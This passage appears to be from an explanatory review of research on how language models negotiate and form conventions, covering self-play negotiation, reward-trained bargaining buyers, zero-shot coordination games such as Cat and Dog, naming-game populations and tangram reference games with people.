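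The dialogues grew much longer in the cooperative game, which caused more trouble. A copy of the model reads every word, but some people did not read the long messages in full and recorded the wrong division. Scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The fall may have been considerable, since a perfect deal averages 15 points and a model that reaches a deal with people in only 64% of games should average no more than about 10. This looks like the start of pragmatic drift, in which fluent messages fail with people.

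Self-play did worst in the zero-sum version, even though theory favours it there. The models learned to reach deals with copies of themselves but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests they often failed to reach a deal with people. A player in a zero-sum game has no reason to accept a deal that favours the other side, so some of the failures to agree may not have been mistakes.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its copy, and that a model trained on many people's writing may behave like a varied pool of partners, but they tested neither idea. GPT-3.5 is also now an old model. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one without any training, so a stronger model has less to gain from learning the rules, and self-play might affect it differently.

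### Training newer models to bargain harder

Developers usually train language models to be agreeable, which is a poor quality in a negotiator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to resist this habit. Both the buyer and the seller began as Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with freely available weights, and, as in 2017, only one of the two learned, here the buyer. If they agree on a price, the buyer receives

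reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

which is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. No deal also earns 0, and an offer above the budget earns −1.

The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers. The seller then began to walk away, and the buyer raised its offers. Later the buyer lowered them again but argued for them over more turns, and about 90% of negotiations that could succeed ended in a deal. In one test the buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product. The untrained model opened at $50 and eventually offered all $56. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30, telling the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer."

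This is fluent English and a common human bluff. But the practice seller never changes, so it cannot learn to distrust such claims the way a person would after dealing with the buyer repeatedly.

The researchers also tested the buyer with an unfamiliar seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Buyer | Deals with the practice seller | Deals with GPT-5.4 | Reward with the practice seller | Reward with GPT-5.4 |
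|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92% | 75% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73% | 61% | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 91% | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did in the same role, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the buyer learned strategies that transfer to other partners. The rewards support this, but the buyer's deal rate fell by 17 percentage points with the new seller, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Part of the drop comes from the new seller being tougher, since the untrained buyer's rate fell too, by 13 points. No people took part, so we don't know how often they would walk away.

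Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, haggling over Craigslist items and arranging meetings. The reward depends only on the outcome. In Deal or No Deal, the reward rises fastest around the best share a player could get from an efficient and fair division, so the model gains most by moving from a poor deal to a reasonable one.

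On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score across the six tasks rose from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.2 (0.61) and below the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71). The gain in Deal or No Deal was modest, from 0.58 to 0.66. The share of buyers' opening offers that were below their target price rose from 3% before training to 78% after.

These scores come from simulated scenarios without human partners. They show that reward can remove a model's tendency to give in, as Hua and colleagues intended. Whether people will still make deals with the trained model is a separate question, as it was for the 2017 bots.

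### Can separate models agree on a signal?

In negotiation, the players can talk until they understand each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied games in which they cannot. Their nine problems fall into three groups:

- **Moving.** Two players must pass each other in a narrow tunnel, or cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.
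- **Signalling.** One player must tell the other something through a limited set of actions. This group contains a game called Cat and Dog, two ten-round games based on it, and two tiny versions of Hanabi.
- **Choosing together.** Both players must pick the same lever, or a matching row and column in a grid, at the same moment.

The models played either as text agents, which choose each move after reading a description of the game, or as code agents, which write a program that plays both roles. None of the models received training for the games, and the researchers told them they would play with independently developed partners. As text agents, GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games with copies of themselves and often failed in seven.

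In Cat and Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game at once for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob guesses the animal or declines to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns half a point.

Players who share a code earn 10 points, whether the code is "light on means cat" or "light on means dog." Strangers who each pick a code at random match half the time and average 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it is the best choice with a stranger. The table shows the results for programs that five models wrote for the game.

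| Model | Program's score with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro always wrote the same code, and as a text agent it consistently used "light on" for a cat. It therefore scored perfectly with itself, but its code was useless with models that had chosen the opposite one. A developer who tested Gemini only against itself would have missed this problem. The samples are small, with six programs per model, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance.

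This is the ten-lever problem again, in models that have read much of what people have written. Human text contains several conflicting ways to decide whether a lit bulb means cat or dog. Listing "on" before "off" pairs the lit bulb with the cat, which comes before the dog in the alphabet, while treating off as 0 and on as 1 pairs it with the dog. In German the alphabetical order is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

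The text can help when it does point to one answer. One of the tiny Hanabi games also has two equally good codes, but nearly all the programs matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10. An Other-Play agent could not have found this code, because nothing in the rules favours it.

The text agents also did well in Hint-Guess, where a player shows one of their own cards to indicate a card in the partner's hand. If no card matches the target, people often show the odd one out and expect the partner to reason by elimination. Four models always gave the hint a person would find natural, except that Grok 4.1 Fast did so in only 75% of the hardest type of case. Teams of models matched the scores people had earned in an earlier study, although no people played in this one. The models may therefore have learned from text how people generally imply things,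 even though they have no agreed signals.

Models can also make different choices because of a label. In one game, both players could choose either a lever worth slightly more than the rest or a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Both levers are sensible focal points, but two players who choose different ones get nothing.

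Some models had no stable signaling convention even with their own copies. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

More capable models do not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the light in about 90% of games or more. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest. The experiment did not include stronger models released since then.

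Hayler and colleagues then applied the idea of Other-Play in a short prompt instruction, which told models to avoid any signal or division of roles that an equally good alternative could replace. With this instruction, four models scored exactly 5 in every pairing in Cat and Dog, though with only five games each. The instruction can also make models too cautious. In a ten-round game where players could work out a code as they went, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score with a copy of itself fell from 95.8 to 50.0 because it stopped trying to build a code.

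### Conventions in populations of models

A code can also spread through a group whose members meet in pairs. The usual test is the naming game, where two agents in each round pick a word from a short list without consulting each other and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its recent results. A single word often takes over the group, even though agents are not rewarded for group-wide agreement.

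*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ashery and colleagues, reports that populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama models from Meta usually kept a word once they had settled on it. However, a large enough minority that always used another word could overturn that choice.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such results cannot be told apart from recall, since the models may have seen the game in their training text and may be reproducing its known result. Even without leakage, agreement is weak evidence of social skill, because very simple programs that forget every word except the matching one after each success also converge in this game.

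These conventions differ from those of human groups in speed and stability. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models. The models that settled on a convention did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple programs. In human groups, a committed minority of about 21% to 25% is enough to change the convention. The researchers could estimate this share for seven models, and it was 20% in two and 30% or more in five. In two others, no minority they tried was large enough, and two more formed no convention.

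Larger networks may also fail to reach agreement. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated populations using the recorded choices of four models, and some of these populations had still not settled after 100,000 rounds.

This research compared models with people but never had them play together. The words in the naming game are as interchangeable as the ten levers, so the games show that models can form conventions among themselves but provide little evidence about whether they would give up human ones.

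### GPT-5 and people describe the same pictures

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, paired a model with people in a game using tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One player describes a figure so that the other can pick it out of a grid, and the players swap roles after each turn. Each of the ten figures comes up five times over 50 turns.

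When people refer to the same thing repeatedly, they usually begin with a long description and shorten it until a phrase like "the ice skater" is enough. One study compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. The 109 students who took part were not told whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Correct in the first ten turns | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
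|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

Two copies of GPT-5 were more accurate than two people, so the model can coordinate through language. But the copies used long geometric descriptions, which they repeated almost word for word. Only 5% of their messages relied on comparisons such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% of messages between people. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name and GPT-5 did not adopt it.

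In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of two people, and the partners reused each other's words less. Copying human style was not enough, and Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must also see the figures in similar ways, as two people or two copies of the model do but a person and a model may not.

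The model's weights did not change during these games, so reward training cannot have caused the failure. Within a single conversation, a model that starts with human language can reach an understanding with its copy that a person does not share. Researchers dispute whether two copies adapt to each other at all. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that multimodal models, which process images as well as text, succeed in such games without forming agreements specific to a partner. Their wording may be similar because copies already share a style and vocabulary. Jones and colleagues reply in effect that their copies began at only 56%, so the copies must have learned something during the game.

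Training may also bring models closer to people. Jones and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, in which models that handle both images and text formed no conventions until the researchers trained them both to be understood and to keep messages short. After that training, the models formed short conventions with human listeners. The reward penalized long messages, which take people effort but normally take language models none. The model always spoke and the people always listened, so the experiment did not test whether it could adopt a name that a person had proposed.
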